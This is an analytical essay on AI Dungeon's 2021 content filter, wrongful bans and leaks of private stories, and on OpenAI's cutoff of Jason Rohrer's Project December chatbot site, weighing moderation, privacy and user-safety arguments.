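For the operator, the problem is the number of flags to check. At one minute each, 3,270 flags would take about 54 hours to check, enough to occupy nearly seven people for a full day, every day of the week. Vice reported that Latitude had about 20 employees, and Walton said a developer reviewed the cases.

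Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the game only declines to continue and the player can rephrase, eleven needless interruptions for each violation stopped are irritating but arguably tolerable for content this serious. The same ratio is indefensible when the software closes the player's account, as Latitude's first version did.

### Bans for text that the model wrote

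Latitude admits that the first version of its filters used "algorithmic banning" and that it banned some players by mistake, but it does not say how many. Some of these players were presumably banned for permitted text that the filter had misread. In other cases the text did break the rule, but the player had not written it.

This second kind of mistake follows from how the game worked. Suppose the model adds a forbidden sentence that the player did not ask for, and she ignores or misses it. When she types her next action, the new prompt still contains that sentence, so a filter that checks the prompt finds a violation in what looks like her input.

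An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's article said that players who submitted the model's own text back to it were automatically banned. The comment is weak evidence by itself, but Latitude's later apology supports it, since the company admitted that it had banned some players for content they had not written.

Players had an undo button, so it is fair to say that someone who kept forbidden passages and built on them for page after page made a choice, even if the model wrote every word. But keeping one passage is a poor basis for an automatic ban, because the software cannot distinguish a player who wanted it from one who was reading quickly. Players also may not have known that they had to delete the model's mistakes to keep their accounts, and Latitude concedes that it failed to communicate clearly what was going on.

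Latitude's software received each continuation from OpenAI, so it could have recorded which passages the model wrote and checked them separately. If the model's text broke the rule, the game could have discarded it and requested another continuation. Only text that the player had typed would then have counted against her.

Human review was the other obvious safeguard. Latitude explained on Discord that a moderator would stop reading if a flag seemed wrong, and might look at the player's other stories if it seemed right. A careful moderator could quickly have cleared the flag on the laptop. But review was itself one of the players' main grievances, so Latitude could not use it to reduce wrongful bans without adding to the complaints about privacy. Latitude says that OpenAI required it to moderate stories manually, and that it stopped doing so in August 2021.

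### The dispute over fiction

Few players defended the forbidden stories themselves, but many asked what the ban was for. One ended a list of complaints on Twitter, which TechSpot reproduced, with "How the fuck will this actually protect any real person". No child takes part in making a text story, and the private ones had no audience beyond the player. A Techdirt reader went further and argued that fiction might reduce the demand for real abuse material.

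Neither that reader nor the companies offered evidence about how such stories affect behavior, so their exchange did not settle the question. A better defense of the ban is that OpenAI's model composed the text, on OpenAI's computers, for a fee. That made OpenAI more like a ghostwriter than a seller of blank notebooks, and a ghostwriter can turn down a commission without proving that the book would hurt somebody. This argument justifies refusing to generate the text, but it is a much weaker justification for searching a player's other stories or closing an account over a single match.

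The hardest testimony for Latitude came from CabbieCat, a player who had been sexually abused as a child and used the game to deal with it. CabbieCat told Vice that being able to pause or edit a scene at will made the game an excellent therapeutic tool, and that the changes did not feel intended to protect people like them. A filter cannot detect why somebody is writing. Latitude had sold the game as a private space where people could write anything, and some had used it in this way, though the company could have answered that a general-purpose game is the wrong place for such work.

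Countries' laws treat written fiction differently. In the United States, the federal definition of child pornography covers visual depictions, and the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that Congress could not ban images merely because they appear to show minors, if no real child was involved. Text can still be illegal if it is obscene, which under *Miller v. California* (1973) requires, among other things, that the work lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Prosecutors have occasionally brought obscenity cases over written stories, mostly against people who distributed them. In England and Wales, the possession offenses in 2021 also concerned images, including drawings, but the law on obscene publications could apply to published text.

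Canada is much stricter. Its Criminal Code extends the offense to written material whose dominant characteristic is describing, for a sexual purpose, unlawful sexual activity with a person under 18, and possession alone can be a crime. The law allows a defense for work with a legitimate purpose such as art. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada also made an exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for private use. That exception probably would not cover a story written largely by a company's model and stored on the company's servers.

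A private story could therefore be legal in Utah and criminal in Toronto. In its statement, Latitude called the forbidden content "child sexual abuse material", a term that in the United States usually refers to images and videos of real children. This wording made the law sound clearer than it was for an American company. Still, an operator with players in many countries had a good practical reason to apply one strict rule to all of them.

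Providers have since written this rule down more explicitly. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, forbids developers to use its models for sexualizing minors "in any context, including fiction or roleplay", whatever the size of their platform. Developers can now read the prohibition before they build anything, which Latitude said it could not do. OpenAI reports that some users still try to generate content apparently intended to fulfill sexual fantasies involving minors.

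### The fear of a wider ban

On the day of the test, a player called Wolfe predicted that the ban would extend beyond content involving minors. In a Discord message that Utah Business quotes, he conceded that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but he worried about investing in a product whose owner could arbitrarily expand its enforcement over time.

Arguments like this are often weak, since any rule could in principle grow. Latitude had also promised to keep allowing adult content, violence and profanity, and it had a strong commercial reason to keep that promise because many of its players wrote erotica. But Wolfe had some evidence, since players had found that the test also blocked stories with bestiality, which the next day's statement did not list among its targets.

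Latitude could promise only what it controlled. OpenAI could impose a stricter rule at any time, and its existing filter did not distinguish between sex involving minors and sex between adults. Wolfe was partly right. In its August update, Latitude wrote about sparing players from "broader filters that go beyond Latitude's content policies", so for part of that summer OpenAI's filter had been stopping play over content that Latitude allowed. The broader blocking ended when Latitude and OpenAI agreed to send such requests to other models instead.

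### What later research found about users and filters

The AI Dungeon players' revolt was one of the first large disputes over moderation in a generative AI product. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a systematic study of such disputes by University of Chicago researchers, examines both the rules companies publish and the experiences users report.

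In late 2024, the researchers collected the policies of 14 American online tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. To study users' experiences, they searched seven Reddit communities for words such as "censor", "ban" and "filter" and found 5,185 posts. They removed the irrelevant ones by hand, leaving 1,123, and drew a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments. At least two researchers coded each post and comment for what had gone well or badly. The sample covered the use of six of the tools for creative tasks, such as writing fiction or making pictures.

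Users generally reported that the tools did block clearly malicious requests, and some were glad of it. Their complaints resembled those about AI Dungeon in 2021. Users of five of the six tools reported false positives. One could not request a "headshot", meaning a portrait, apparently because the word also has a violent meaning, and others found that harmless requests for pictures of children could set off filters against child abuse. Users of five tools also reported that a filter blocked one request but allowed another just like it. With all six tools, writers of horror, fantasy or romance complained that the filters did not take into account that they were writing fiction.

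Some users adapted by asking for less. One described having an idea, fearing arbitrary warnings, and then not trying anything. AetherDevSecOps, a security researcher who examined AI Dungeon in April 2021, had expected a similar effect on its players, writing that they now had to mentally check whether their input was appropriate.

Gao and colleagues also found that the companies' policies gave users little help after a filter had acted. Only 5 of the 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and those appeals were mostly for account restrictions, not blocked text. One user waited five months to recover an account. Latitude apologized for banning players over text they had not written, but the policies of 12 of the 14 tools made users liable for the output as well as for what they typed.

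The study cannot show how often filters make mistakes, because the researchers searched for words that people use when they are annoyed, and users whose stories go through without trouble have no reason to post about it. The study also counted tools in which at least some users reported a problem, so "five of six" does not mean that most users had it. The researchers left the two products closest to AI Dungeon out of this part of the study, Character.AI because people use it for role-play and NovelAI because it moderated almost nothing.

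The University of Chicago's summary of the study lists "soft moderation" among the recommendations, which means warning users where possible instead of blocking them. A warning would have been enough for the owner of the laptop, but it would not have met OpenAI's demand when players were deliberately writing sexual stories about children.

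## Who read players' private stories, April to August 2021

To enforce the ban, people sometimes read stories that players had never published. An unpublished story in AI Dungeon was hidden from other players unless its author shared it, but Latitude stored the text and OpenAI's model processed it. In spring 2021, a security researcher and a freelance worker also obtained private stories, and the freelancer posted extracts online.

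### From the player to a labelling contractor

Latitude stored the full text of private stories with the player's username so that players could return to them. These stories could include personal details, such as the player's town or a relative's name. From late April 2021, a Latitude developer could read a private story if the new filter flagged it. Vice quotes Latitude's three purposes for this review: improving the filter, enforcing its policies and complying with the law. Somebody had to read a flagged story to find out whether it broke the rules, so Walton's statement that moderators looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that did can't be quite right.

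OpenAI received the story in overlapping prompts that together contained nearly all of it. Encryption could not have prevented this. Latitude now encrypts stored stories, but the software decrypts whatever it passes to the model because, according to Latitude's help pages, the AI cannot process encrypted text.

The provider's computers therefore had to process readable text, but no person had to read it. OpenAI chose to send some of it to a data labelling vendor, which used contractors from a company called Taskup to label it. A labeller reads a passage and records its category, and a classifier learns from many of these labels. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could detect sexual content involving minors.

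*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers picked text for labelling. They drew a large random sample from real use of OpenAI's products, masked anything that might identify a person, and scored each passage with their latest classifier. They then selected some passages at random and others because they scored above a threshold for a forbidden category. If OpenAI worked in a similar way in 2021, a private erotic story was much more likely to reach a labeller than a story with no forbidden content. The paper describes the 2022 system, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI masked names a year earlier.

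### The security flaw

On 18 April 2021, before Latitude switched on the filter, the researcher AetherDevSecOps found a flaw in the game's API, through which players' devices fetched stories from Latitude's servers. OpenAI's API was not involved. *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) says that anyone who knew of the flaw could have read unpublished stories in bulk, at about 1,000 requests a minute, going back to 16 December 2019.

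The researcher told Latitude about the flaw on 19 April and published the report on 28 April, after the company had fixed it. The researcher had found the same flaw once before. Latitude fixed it the first time, but it came back, so this time the researcher told the players too, hoping their attention would make the company more careful.

In *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude says the researcher went public because the company took too long to disclose the incident. But the researcher waited only nine days and gave a different reason. Latitude also dates the access to 15–19 April. According to the researcher, players created the downloaded stories on those dates, and the download took a few hours on 18 and 19 April.

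Latitude waited nearly six months to notify the affected players, according to Gizmodo Australia (2021). The exposed data included story text, usernames, titles and invitation codes for multiplayer games, but no passwords or email addresses. A username can identify someone who uses it elsewhere. Latitude says that, to its knowledge, only the researcher exploited the flaw, and the researcher claims to have deleted the stories. Outsiders can't verify either statement. The researcher also found that Latitude had no alarm for abnormal traffic, so an earlier intruder might have gone unnoticed.

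While making repairs, Latitude disabled several of the game's functions, including the feedback form. Players who filled it in apparently saw no sign that their feedback hadn't arrived. This happened around the filter's launch, when players had a lot to report.

### What the exposed stories contained

The researcher downloaded all 343,000 adventures created in four days, which contained 12 million actions by players and the model. To study what players typed, the researcher removed the model's text, multiplayer games, the opening text of scenarios, copied adventures and any adventures beyond a player's first five. That left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million player actions.

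Software then searched these actions for words on two lists. One list held words that the researcher considered exclusively sexual, and the other held words that can also have an innocent meaning. An adventure counted as "not safe for work" (NSFW) if the player had typed a word from either list, and also as explicit if the word was on the first. The software classed 59,100 adventures (31.4%) as explicit and 87,300 (46.3%) as NSFW, including the explicit ones.

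The researcher called both percentages lower bounds because the word lists were not exhaustive, so the software missed any story whose sexual vocabulary was not on them. It also missed scenes in which the player typed something mild and the model supplied the rest. But word lists can also flag stories that aren't sexual. The adventures averaged about 21 player actions, and one listed word in any of them was enough to class the whole adventure. This matters little for the explicit class if the researcher chose the words well. The NSFW figure is less reliable and may be too high or too low, because about 28,000 adventures, or 15% of the sample, are in it only because of words that can have an innocent meaning.

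The percentages are also shares of adventures, not of players, although the researcher wrote that "almost half of the userbase" was involved with NSFW stories. If every player had five adventures in the sample, the explicit share of 31.4% could mean that just under a third of players wrote only explicit stories, or that every player wrote one or two. The four days ran from Thursday to Sunday, and people may play differently at weekends.

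The researcher also did not count stories that sexualized minors, so the analysis doesn't show whether they were common or rare. It does show how sensitive the data was. The researcher compared breaking into it to hacking an adult website, because both would create the same opportunities for blackmail.

### The extracts on 4chan

On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that somebody had posted about 100 clippings from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, the company traced the clippings to Taskup, which it had never used, and asked OpenAI whether it knew the name. OpenAI investigated and replied that its labelling vendor was using Taskup and that a single contractor there was responsible. The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Some of that text came from AI Dungeon, and Latitude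 says OpenAI had shared it without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Nobody published it, and Latitude says it collected no personal details except the email addresses players used to log in. It says the player may have typed real names and places into a story. If so, removing usernames before sending the text to labellers would not have protected that player, just as it would not have protected the woman who named a murder victim after her sister.

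OpenAI does not appear to have published any account of the incident, so nearly everything known about it comes from Latitude. As with the unsafe training data, Latitude had reasons to blame others. But it included details that reflect badly on it, such as its slowness in telling players, and it attributed the leak to one contractor rather than to OpenAI's staff. Its claim about permission is the least certain part, because Latitude does not describe what its contract allowed OpenAI to do with the text, and a company can agree to a broad data clause without knowing which vendors will see the text.

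Latitude gives two reasons for the delay. Its lawyers advised it to say nothing publicly until it had reported the leak to every jurisdiction covered by the GDPR, the European data protection law. Latitude now calls this unnecessary. OpenAI also had to approve all of Latitude's communications at the time, and took longer to give permission than Latitude would have liked. It is unclear how much of the delay was OpenAI's fault, but the arrangement was bad either way, because OpenAI could hold up a warning to people with whom it had no direct contact, and had an interest in keeping the leak quiet since it came from OpenAI's own chain of vendors.

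### The privacy objection and the case for human review

Players who objected to the review generally accepted that Latitude could police what they published. Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed because Latitude would read "private fictional literary content". One man told Vice that he used the game for sexual fantasies that his wife did not want to explore. He called an algorithm's mistaken match "a poor excuse to invade my privacy once", and thought it worse to then read his other stories. CabbieCat compared the changes to learning that there had always been a hidden camera in the bedroom. Jason Rohrer objected to monitoring private conversations on Project December for similar reasons.

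Latitude's best argument for the review was that somebody had to correct the filter's mistakes. But a bad filter also makes the review more intrusive, because moderators read more permitted writing. Even with the fairly good filter in the invented example, most flagged passages a moderator opens are permitted, and in this game much of that writing would be erotica.

OpenAI's best argument was that a provider can't enforce a rule on text it never sees. Players who generated forbidden stories could keep them private, so a rule that applied only to published stories would have been easy to evade. This justifies checking private text with software, which adds little intrusion because the text passes through the provider's computers anyway. The software could refuse to continue a story without keeping a copy. The argument doesn't show that a person has to read the story, let alone a vendor's subcontractor.

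To correct false positives, Latitude could have let players choose whether to share the flagged text. Someone whose mention of a laptop had set off the filter would gladly have submitted the sentence. Latitude has since adopted a similar rule. Its *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* says that staff read players' inputs only with permission for support, or when players include them in feedback.

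If the operator reads only stories that players agree to submit, it won't learn what its filter misses, because people who write forbidden stories won't submit them. To measure that, somebody has to read a random sample of unflagged text, most of it by people who have done nothing wrong. Building a better classifier also takes labelled examples. PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave* reports that OpenAI made this general argument in defending its later labelling work in Kenya, calling the classification of harmful material "a necessary step" towards tools that detect it. Workers there said the graphic text had left them mentally scarred.

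On balance, some human reading was justified, but much less than Latitude and OpenAI allowed. A labeller can usually judge a short passage without knowing who wrote it or what else they have written. Looking through a player's other stories is far more intrusive, and Latitude should have done it only in serious cases where it was considering a ban and the flagged story left real doubt.

### What notice and data limits would have changed

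Two months after Walton said he did not intend to police players' stories, Latitude's staff were reading flagged ones. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that players were asking how the company stored their stories and who at the company could see them. Even a week's notice would have let players delete stories, remove real names or leave. It would also have let people who had written forbidden stories delete the evidence, but it would not have stopped Latitude from meeting OpenAI's main demand, that the game stop generating such stories.

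Latitude could not warn players that outside labellers would read their text, because it did not know. If OpenAI had told it, Latitude could also have asked for safeguards or tried to refuse, although refusing would have been risky because OpenAI was its only provider and could cut it off.

Notice alone would not have stopped a contractor from copying text off a screen, but limits on the data would have reduced the damage. OpenAI could have sent short, unconnected passages and replaced every personal name and place name in them. Masking only the real names is difficult because software can't tell the player's sister from an invented character. Replacing all the names avoids that problem and would rarely change the label.

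Latitude's own storage needed different limits. It could not delete stories after a month, because players wanted to return to them. Encryption might not have stopped the April leak, since a server that wrongly accepts a stranger's request may decrypt the story before sending it. But Latitude could delete spare copies. According to Latitude's *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022*, intruders reached a backup of old text that the game had sent to models and received from them. The backup contained no usernames, and Latitude could have deleted it without players noticing.

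OpenAI later adopted several limits of this kind. In March 2023, it stopped using text sent through the API to improve its services unless the customer opted in, and introduced a 30-day limit on keeping the text, as TechCrunch reported in *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*. A copy of OpenAI's *Data usage policies* adds that contractors could receive only selected, de-identified portions for safety purposes, under confidentiality obligations, and that the 30-day limit applied to them too. De-identification could have removed the details that the Taskup contractor claimed to have, but the time limit would not have affected extracts the contractor had already copied.

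The exception for safety purposes is also broad enough to cover the work that led to the leak. OpenAI's *Business terms* now bar the company from using customers' content to develop or improve its services but let it use that content to enforce its policies. Labelling players' stories to build a better detector arguably counts as both improving a service and enforcing a policy.

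## Project December and its shutdown, 2020 to September 2021

Latitude kept its access to GPT-3 by filtering players' stories and letting its staff read some of them. Jason Rohrer refused to filter or monitor conversations on Project December, his chatbot site, and OpenAI ended his access in September 2021. Rohrer had released 19 video games since 2004, doing nearly all the work himself, and he also built Project December mostly alone, with help from one sound designer.

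### How the site worked

Rohrer began with GPT-2, which he ran on rented servers. *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, 2021), a San Francisco Chronicle article, describes how Rohrer asked the model to write a novel from passages by Thomas Pynchon. It produced some striking sentences, then got stuck or drifted off the subject. Rohrer found that the model stayed coherent for much longer when it wrote only a line or two before a person wrote the next. On the developer podcast CodeNewbie, he said that a model left to finish a recipe for banana cream pie may start sensibly and end by adding a ground-up mouse. In a conversation, a person steps in every couple of sentences and keeps the text on its subject.

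Project December opened in the summer of 2020 and looked like an old computer terminal. Users could talk to ready-made bots, including Samantha, a friendly companion named after the AI in the film *Her*, and C41N, an evil AI that called people cockroaches. Both could run on GPT-3. They behaved differently because Rohrer had put different text at the start of each bot's conversations.

Users could also write that text themselves. They gave the bot a name, a paragraph introducing the bot and the person talking to it, and one example of something it might say. They then chose GPT-2 or GPT-3. Suppose a user called Sam invents Odile, a retired ferry captain. When he asks his first question, the software sends the model a prompt with roughly these parts:

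1. The introductory paragraph, which explains that Odile distrusts weather forecasts and that Sam has just bought a small boat.
2. Odile's name and Sam's sample of how she talks: "Forecast said sun, so I packed a coat."
3. Sam's name and his question about whether to go sailing on Sunday.
4. Odile's name again, with nothing after it.

The most likely continuation is an answer in Odile's voice, perhaps that Sunday is fine if Sam enjoys rowing home. The model may then write Sam's next line, because that is what usually follows in a written dialogue, so Rohrer's software had to remove such lines. It also rejected any reply that exactly repeated the bot's last line or the user's, since the model tended to continue any repetition in the prompt. As in AI Dungeon, each exchange became part of the next prompt and earlier text eventually dropped out, so Sam's name might be missing from the prompt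 ten minutes after he gave it.

The sample line strongly affected how a bot replied. Rohrer said newcomers often pasted in a long passage and got a bot that answered everything with a whole paragraph. He also set the model's temperature to 1, which made it choose words at random in proportion to their probabilities. At 0, it would always have chosen the most likely word. Two bots made from the same text could therefore turn out quite differently. If Sam started Odile again, for example, the captain might be much ruder.

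Sam wrote nearly all of Odile's prompt, and Rohrer's software added little beyond the names. This made Project December a clear example of what OpenAI called an open-ended application. Rohrer could not predict which characters people would create, and one user created about 125.

An account cost $5 and came with 1,000 credits. A short reply used one credit on GPT-2 and six credits, worth about three cents, on GPT-3. OpenAI charged Rohrer for the prompt as well as the reply, at a rate he remembered as about six cents per thousand words, so on these figures a reply late in a long conversation could cost him more than the user had paid for it. He did not want users to discover after a conversation that they had used half their credits, so he made them assign a fixed number to each bot at the start. A bot with 100 credits lasted about 100 short replies on GPT-2 and about 16 on GPT-3.

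Users could not add credits later. When about a fifth of the credits remained, visual static began to obscure the bot's words, and at the end a red message announced that the "matrix", the site's term for a bot, was dead. The software then wiped its memory of the conversation. Rohrer liked the emotional effect of having to say goodbye, but it meant that users could end up watching a bot they had grown attached to die. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* credits the site with bringing out the technology's strangeness, whereas most digital games aim for immersion.

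### A borrowed login and a simulated fiancée

Rohrer was not an approved beta tester for GPT-3, but one of his Twitter followers sent him a login, and he used it to connect Project December to the model. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, later wrote that OpenAI had allowed the site to go live and then terminated it. The first part is probably wrong, since Rohrer told CodeNewbie that the site had existed only by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

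Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer in Ontario, was using the site by September 2020. His fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died of a liver disease eight years earlier, at 23. He gave the site a sample of her old messages and an introduction he had spent an hour writing, chose GPT-3, and talked to the resulting chatbot on and off for ten hours. He returned for shorter conversations until March 2021. He posted part of a transcript on Reddit. Rohrer saw it there and told Fagone, a reporter who had covered Rohrer's work before.

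The Chronicle published Fagone's article on 23 July 2021. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), the project then quickly became more popular, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, and OpenAI raised concerns within days of the article. Either the publicity or the request could have alerted OpenAI. OpenAI could also have found the site months earlier, because users had a public Reddit forum for it and every GPT-3 conversation passed through OpenAI's computers.

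### Three conditions and a refusal

OpenAI told Rohrer by email that there were "numerous ways in which your product doesn't conform to OpenAI's use case guidelines". In the passages that The Algorithmic Bridge quotes, the company also acknowledged that some users had found value in the site and offered to help him make it comply. He would have to meet three conditions to keep his access.

| Reported condition | Basis in OpenAI's rules | Effect on Project December |
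|---|---|---|
| No bots designed by users | Strong, because a bot for social conversation needed reliable limits on its topics | Odile and the simulated Jessica would go |
| A filter for sensitive topics | Strong, because the rules excluded flirtatious and sexual bots and OpenAI had its own filter for operators | Samantha would become much tamer |
| Automated monitoring for toxic language | Weaker, because OpenAI listed monitoring as one of several ways to limit misuse | Software would check conversations that Rohrer had left alone |

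The chatbot rules that developers quoted on OpenAI's forum did not mention user-designed bots, but an operator can hardly keep a bot to a few topics if users write its character. The reported conditions were milder than the rules on one point, since the rules would probably have excluded Samantha altogether. *My Friend Samantha (The A.I.)*, from the public radio program To the Best of Our Knowledge, presents the bot as a remedy for loneliness. Samantha brings up human sexuality without being asked in the conversation it reproduces.

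Accounts of the monitoring condition differ. Futurism describes an automated tool, but Rohrer told CodeNewbie that OpenAI wanted him to record all conversations and flag some of them. Recording every conversation would have intruded on users' privacy much more than an automated tool.

Rohrer refused, and on 1 September he posted OpenAI's termination email on Twitter, calling it "Samantha's death sentence". He told the bot that OpenAI would shut it down at ten the next morning. The Algorithmic Bridge dates the bot's end to 11 September, while Futurism says that losing GPT-3 left Samantha on weaker models and that Rohrer then closed it himself. On 11 September, in a tweet that Gadgets 360 (2021) reproduces, he claimed that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and terminating any account that used it. OpenAI received the prompts, so it could have done this, but the tweet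 gives no evidence that it did.

OpenAI said almost nothing in public. It made nobody available to the Chronicle and did not answer The Register, whose interview with Rohrer was the source for most of the later coverage. The emails Rohrer shared confirm that OpenAI considered the site in breach of its rules, offered to work with him, and then ended his access. The coverage relies on Rohrer for the details of the conditions and for OpenAI's worry that users would create racist or overtly sexual bots. The worry about sexual content has some independent support, because The Register found that Samantha could become overtly sexual.

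### The privacy argument

Rohrer told The Register that talking to a bot was "the most private conversation you can have", because no other person took part and nobody could judge the user. No person wrote the replies, but the text passed through his server and, if the user had chosen GPT-3, through OpenAI's as well. The site also stored each bot's creation date, the number of chats and about the last 200 words of conversation. Rohrer retrieved this information, with Barbeau's permission, when the Chronicle wanted to check Barbeau's transcripts, and the stored words matched the transcripts exactly.

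*The Jessica Simulation* states that Rohrer ordinarily could not view users' chats. In *The Simulation of Jessica*, Nieman Storyboard's annotated version of the article, Fagone says instead that Rohrer normally did not look. The second version fits the facts better because Rohrer could retrieve the text when he had a reason to, so his users' privacy depended on his choosing not to look.

He seems to have shown that restraint, but a provider cannot count on every operator to do the same. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that developers of small companion sites, many of whom work alone, can see users' private chats. It opens with a developer in his Paris flat reading a user's conversation with a bot.

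Rohrer's objection is strongest against recording whole conversations. People told these bots things they had told nobody else, and a complete archive would have been a serious privacy risk, as the leak of AI Dungeon's stories had shown that April. The objection is much weaker against an automated check that keeps no copy, as it was with AI Dungeon. Such a check would have met much of OpenAI's demand, but neither side appears to have proposed it.

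A bot could also involve someone other than its user by imitating them. Barbeau used messages that Pereira had written to him, and her family learned of the simulation only when the Chronicle asked him for an interview. They were kind about it, though her mother avoided the transcript. Users also created bots of living people, including one of Rohrer.

### Consenting adults and users in distress

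Rohrer also argued that "people are consenting adults" who could choose to talk to an AI for their own purposes. By his account, OpenAI worried that a bot might encourage a depressed user to commit suicide, or tell someone how to vote. He conceded to CodeNewbie that encouraging suicide would be horrible, but found the worry about voting silly. He told The Register that the idea of dangerous chatbots "seems laughable".

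This is a good argument for a user like Barbeau, who knew how the site worked, had tried other bots first and treated the simulation as a trick he was playing on himself. It is weaker for someone whose distress brought them to the site and makes it harder for them to judge what the bot writes. Consent also requires knowing that the other party is a machine. Rohrer once played a harmless joke on his wife by connecting a bot to a phone number, giving it the character of the actor Ryan Gosling with a crush on her, and getting her to text it without telling her what it was. She soon worked it out, partly because the answers came so fast and regularly, but she also had the advantage of knowing what her husband had been working on.

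Two later founders, Luke Whiting and Max Ockner, learned more about their users. They used Anthropic's Claude to create AI characters that people could message on Instagram, according to Platformer's 2025 article *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down*. The characters included a math tutor and a financial adviser, but a tarot reader called Iris Winter attracted more interest. After a certain number of free messages, the bots asked for a few dollars to continue.

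The bot received thousands of messages, and its founders, Whiting and Ockner, noticed that a significant number of users were suffering. Some were close to homelessness, and others mentioned thoughts of self-harm. A small group chatted with the bot incessantly. The founders had meant it as entertainment, and they shut it down.

Their experience shows that a product meant for fun can attract vulnerable people, and that its makers may not find out unless they look at the messages. It doesn't show that the bot made anyone worse. People in trouble may be especially likely to consult a tarot reader, human or automated, and some may have felt better for it. Rohrer did not look at users' messages, so he had little basis for calling the danger laughable. An operator unwilling to read conversations could still have software count how many mention suicide, or show a helpline number when one does.

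Research from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, summarized by Platformer, suggests something similar. Most people did not form emotional relationships with ChatGPT, but among those who did, heavy use was correlated with loneliness and emotional dependence. The correlation doesn't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use the chatbot more. Either way, an operator should worry most about its heaviest users, who also bring in the most money if it charges by the message.

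In the same year, the founder of Yara, an AI therapy app, closed it because he thought the risk to people in crisis was too great. According to Fortune (2025), he considered AI useful for everyday stress but dangerous once "someone truly vulnerable reaches out". This is only one founder's judgement, but Yara was designed for mental health and had far better models than GPT-3.

OpenAI also had defenders in 2021. The Next Web's *I can't believe I have to say this* (2021) compares the simulated Jessica to a Ouija board and accepts people using either for comfort, but objects to the hype. Rohrer had told The Register that he was as close as anyone had ever been to talking with a sentient machine, and the article argues that such claims make people trust AI where it can kill them, such as in a Tesla on Autopilot. This is a fair criticism of how Rohrer talked about the product, although he was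 more careful on CodeNewbie, where he said the effect was probably a trick of the reader's mind. It is a poor defense of the cutoff, because none of the three conditions would have changed what he told journalists.

### Whether only GPT-3 could judge what was safe

Rohrer doubted that anyone could build the controls OpenAI wanted. He wrote that automating safety "requires a comprehensive understanding of language", and that only GPT-3, the system OpenAI feared was unsafe, had one. The Algorithmic Bridge called this a compelling argument.

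He was right about crude tools, as AI Dungeon's word filter had shown when it flagged a mention of an old laptop. But a model that produces unsafe text can still be useful for detecting it. GPT-3 might continue a racist speech because the prompt contains the start of one, while a similar model asked to classify the finished speech may well do so correctly. OpenAI's content filter already worked this way. It made plenty of mistakes, but a filter that caught most slurs would have been better than none.

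The argument is stronger for conversations in which no single sentence is offensive. When Barbeau said goodbye after the first night, the bot replied, "I will be here waiting for you." He took this as an ordinary farewell, but a user who was thinking of suicide as a way to rejoin a dead partner could read it as an invitation. OpenAI's filter would probably have passed the line in both cases, since it screened for offensive text. A classifier would need everything the user had written to tell the two cases apart, and sometimes even that would not be enough.

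However, this doesn't support Rohrer's conclusion. If no system in 2021 could recognize a dangerous conversation, nobody could make an open-ended companion reliably safe for distressed users, which is a reason to restrict it. To justify running the site without controls, Rohrer needed to show that such conversations were rare or that the benefits outweighed the harm, and he had no data on either.

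Rohrer had a better objection to broad filtering. He told CodeNewbie that a model should be able to play a racist character, because films about the past need such characters too. A filter that blocked every slur would have ruled out some serious fiction. But he also described how easily a bot's character changed. At a friend's suggestion, he made a bot that begged him to release it and accused him of torture. Its introduction differed by only a few words from that of the contented Samantha. A user could make a bot that encouraged hatred or despair just as easily.

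### Evidence of benefit and harm

The best evidence that Project December helped anyone is Barbeau's own account. In the months after his first conversation with the bot, he felt calmer and less guilty about having outlived Pereira, and he gave the bot some of the credit. He also needed it less, and he ended the last conversation that Fagone describes with about a third of the bot's life unused. Fagone, who reported the story over nine months, told Nieman Storyboard that he thought the chats had eased Barbeau's survivor's guilt, but he also said that unsupervised therapy can be dangerous.

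This is one man's experience, and he might have improved anyway. Another user who tried to simulate a dead relative got less convincing replies. OpenAI acknowledged that some users had found value in the site. That is some evidence of a benefit, since the company was arguing against Rohrer at the time, but it gave no numbers.

None of the coverage identifies a user whom the site harmed. The closest case is Barbeau, who didn't care for the Samantha bot but was disturbed when it pleaded with him to save it as its credits ran out. The lack of reported harm is weak evidence that no one was harmed, because Rohrer did not read the conversations and a user badly upset by a bot had no particular reason to tell him.

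The credit system probably limited dependence somewhat, because long conversations on GPT-3 were expensive and each bot had a fixed life. Someone more desperate might have kept buying credits, but Barbeau decided against making another Jessica, partly because the next one might be angry with him.

Before the cutoff, Pereira's sister Amanda asked the Chronicle what would happen if a grieving person lost access to the AI, and whether they would have to go through the loss a second time. OpenAI's decision put anyone still attached to a GPT-3 bot at risk of that second loss. OpenAI could have reduced the risk by blocking new bots and letting existing ones use up their credits. Rohrer shared the responsibility, because OpenAI had warned him before the termination email and he could have told his users to prepare for the shutdown.

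## What became of both products after the interventions

In mid-August 2021, about two weeks before Rohrer posted OpenAI's termination email, Latitude announced an agreement that kept AI Dungeon on GPT-3. Players would no longer have to stop whenever their text set off OpenAI's filter.

### The August 2021 agreement at AI Dungeon

Latitude's update, which Techdirt quotes, says that its own models would handle any request that triggered the filter. It gives only the outline, but a turn of the game would have gone roughly like this:

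1. OpenAI's filter checks the text that the game sends.
2. If the filter passes the text, GPT-3 writes the continuation.
3. If the filter flags the text, one of Latitude's models writes the continuation instead.

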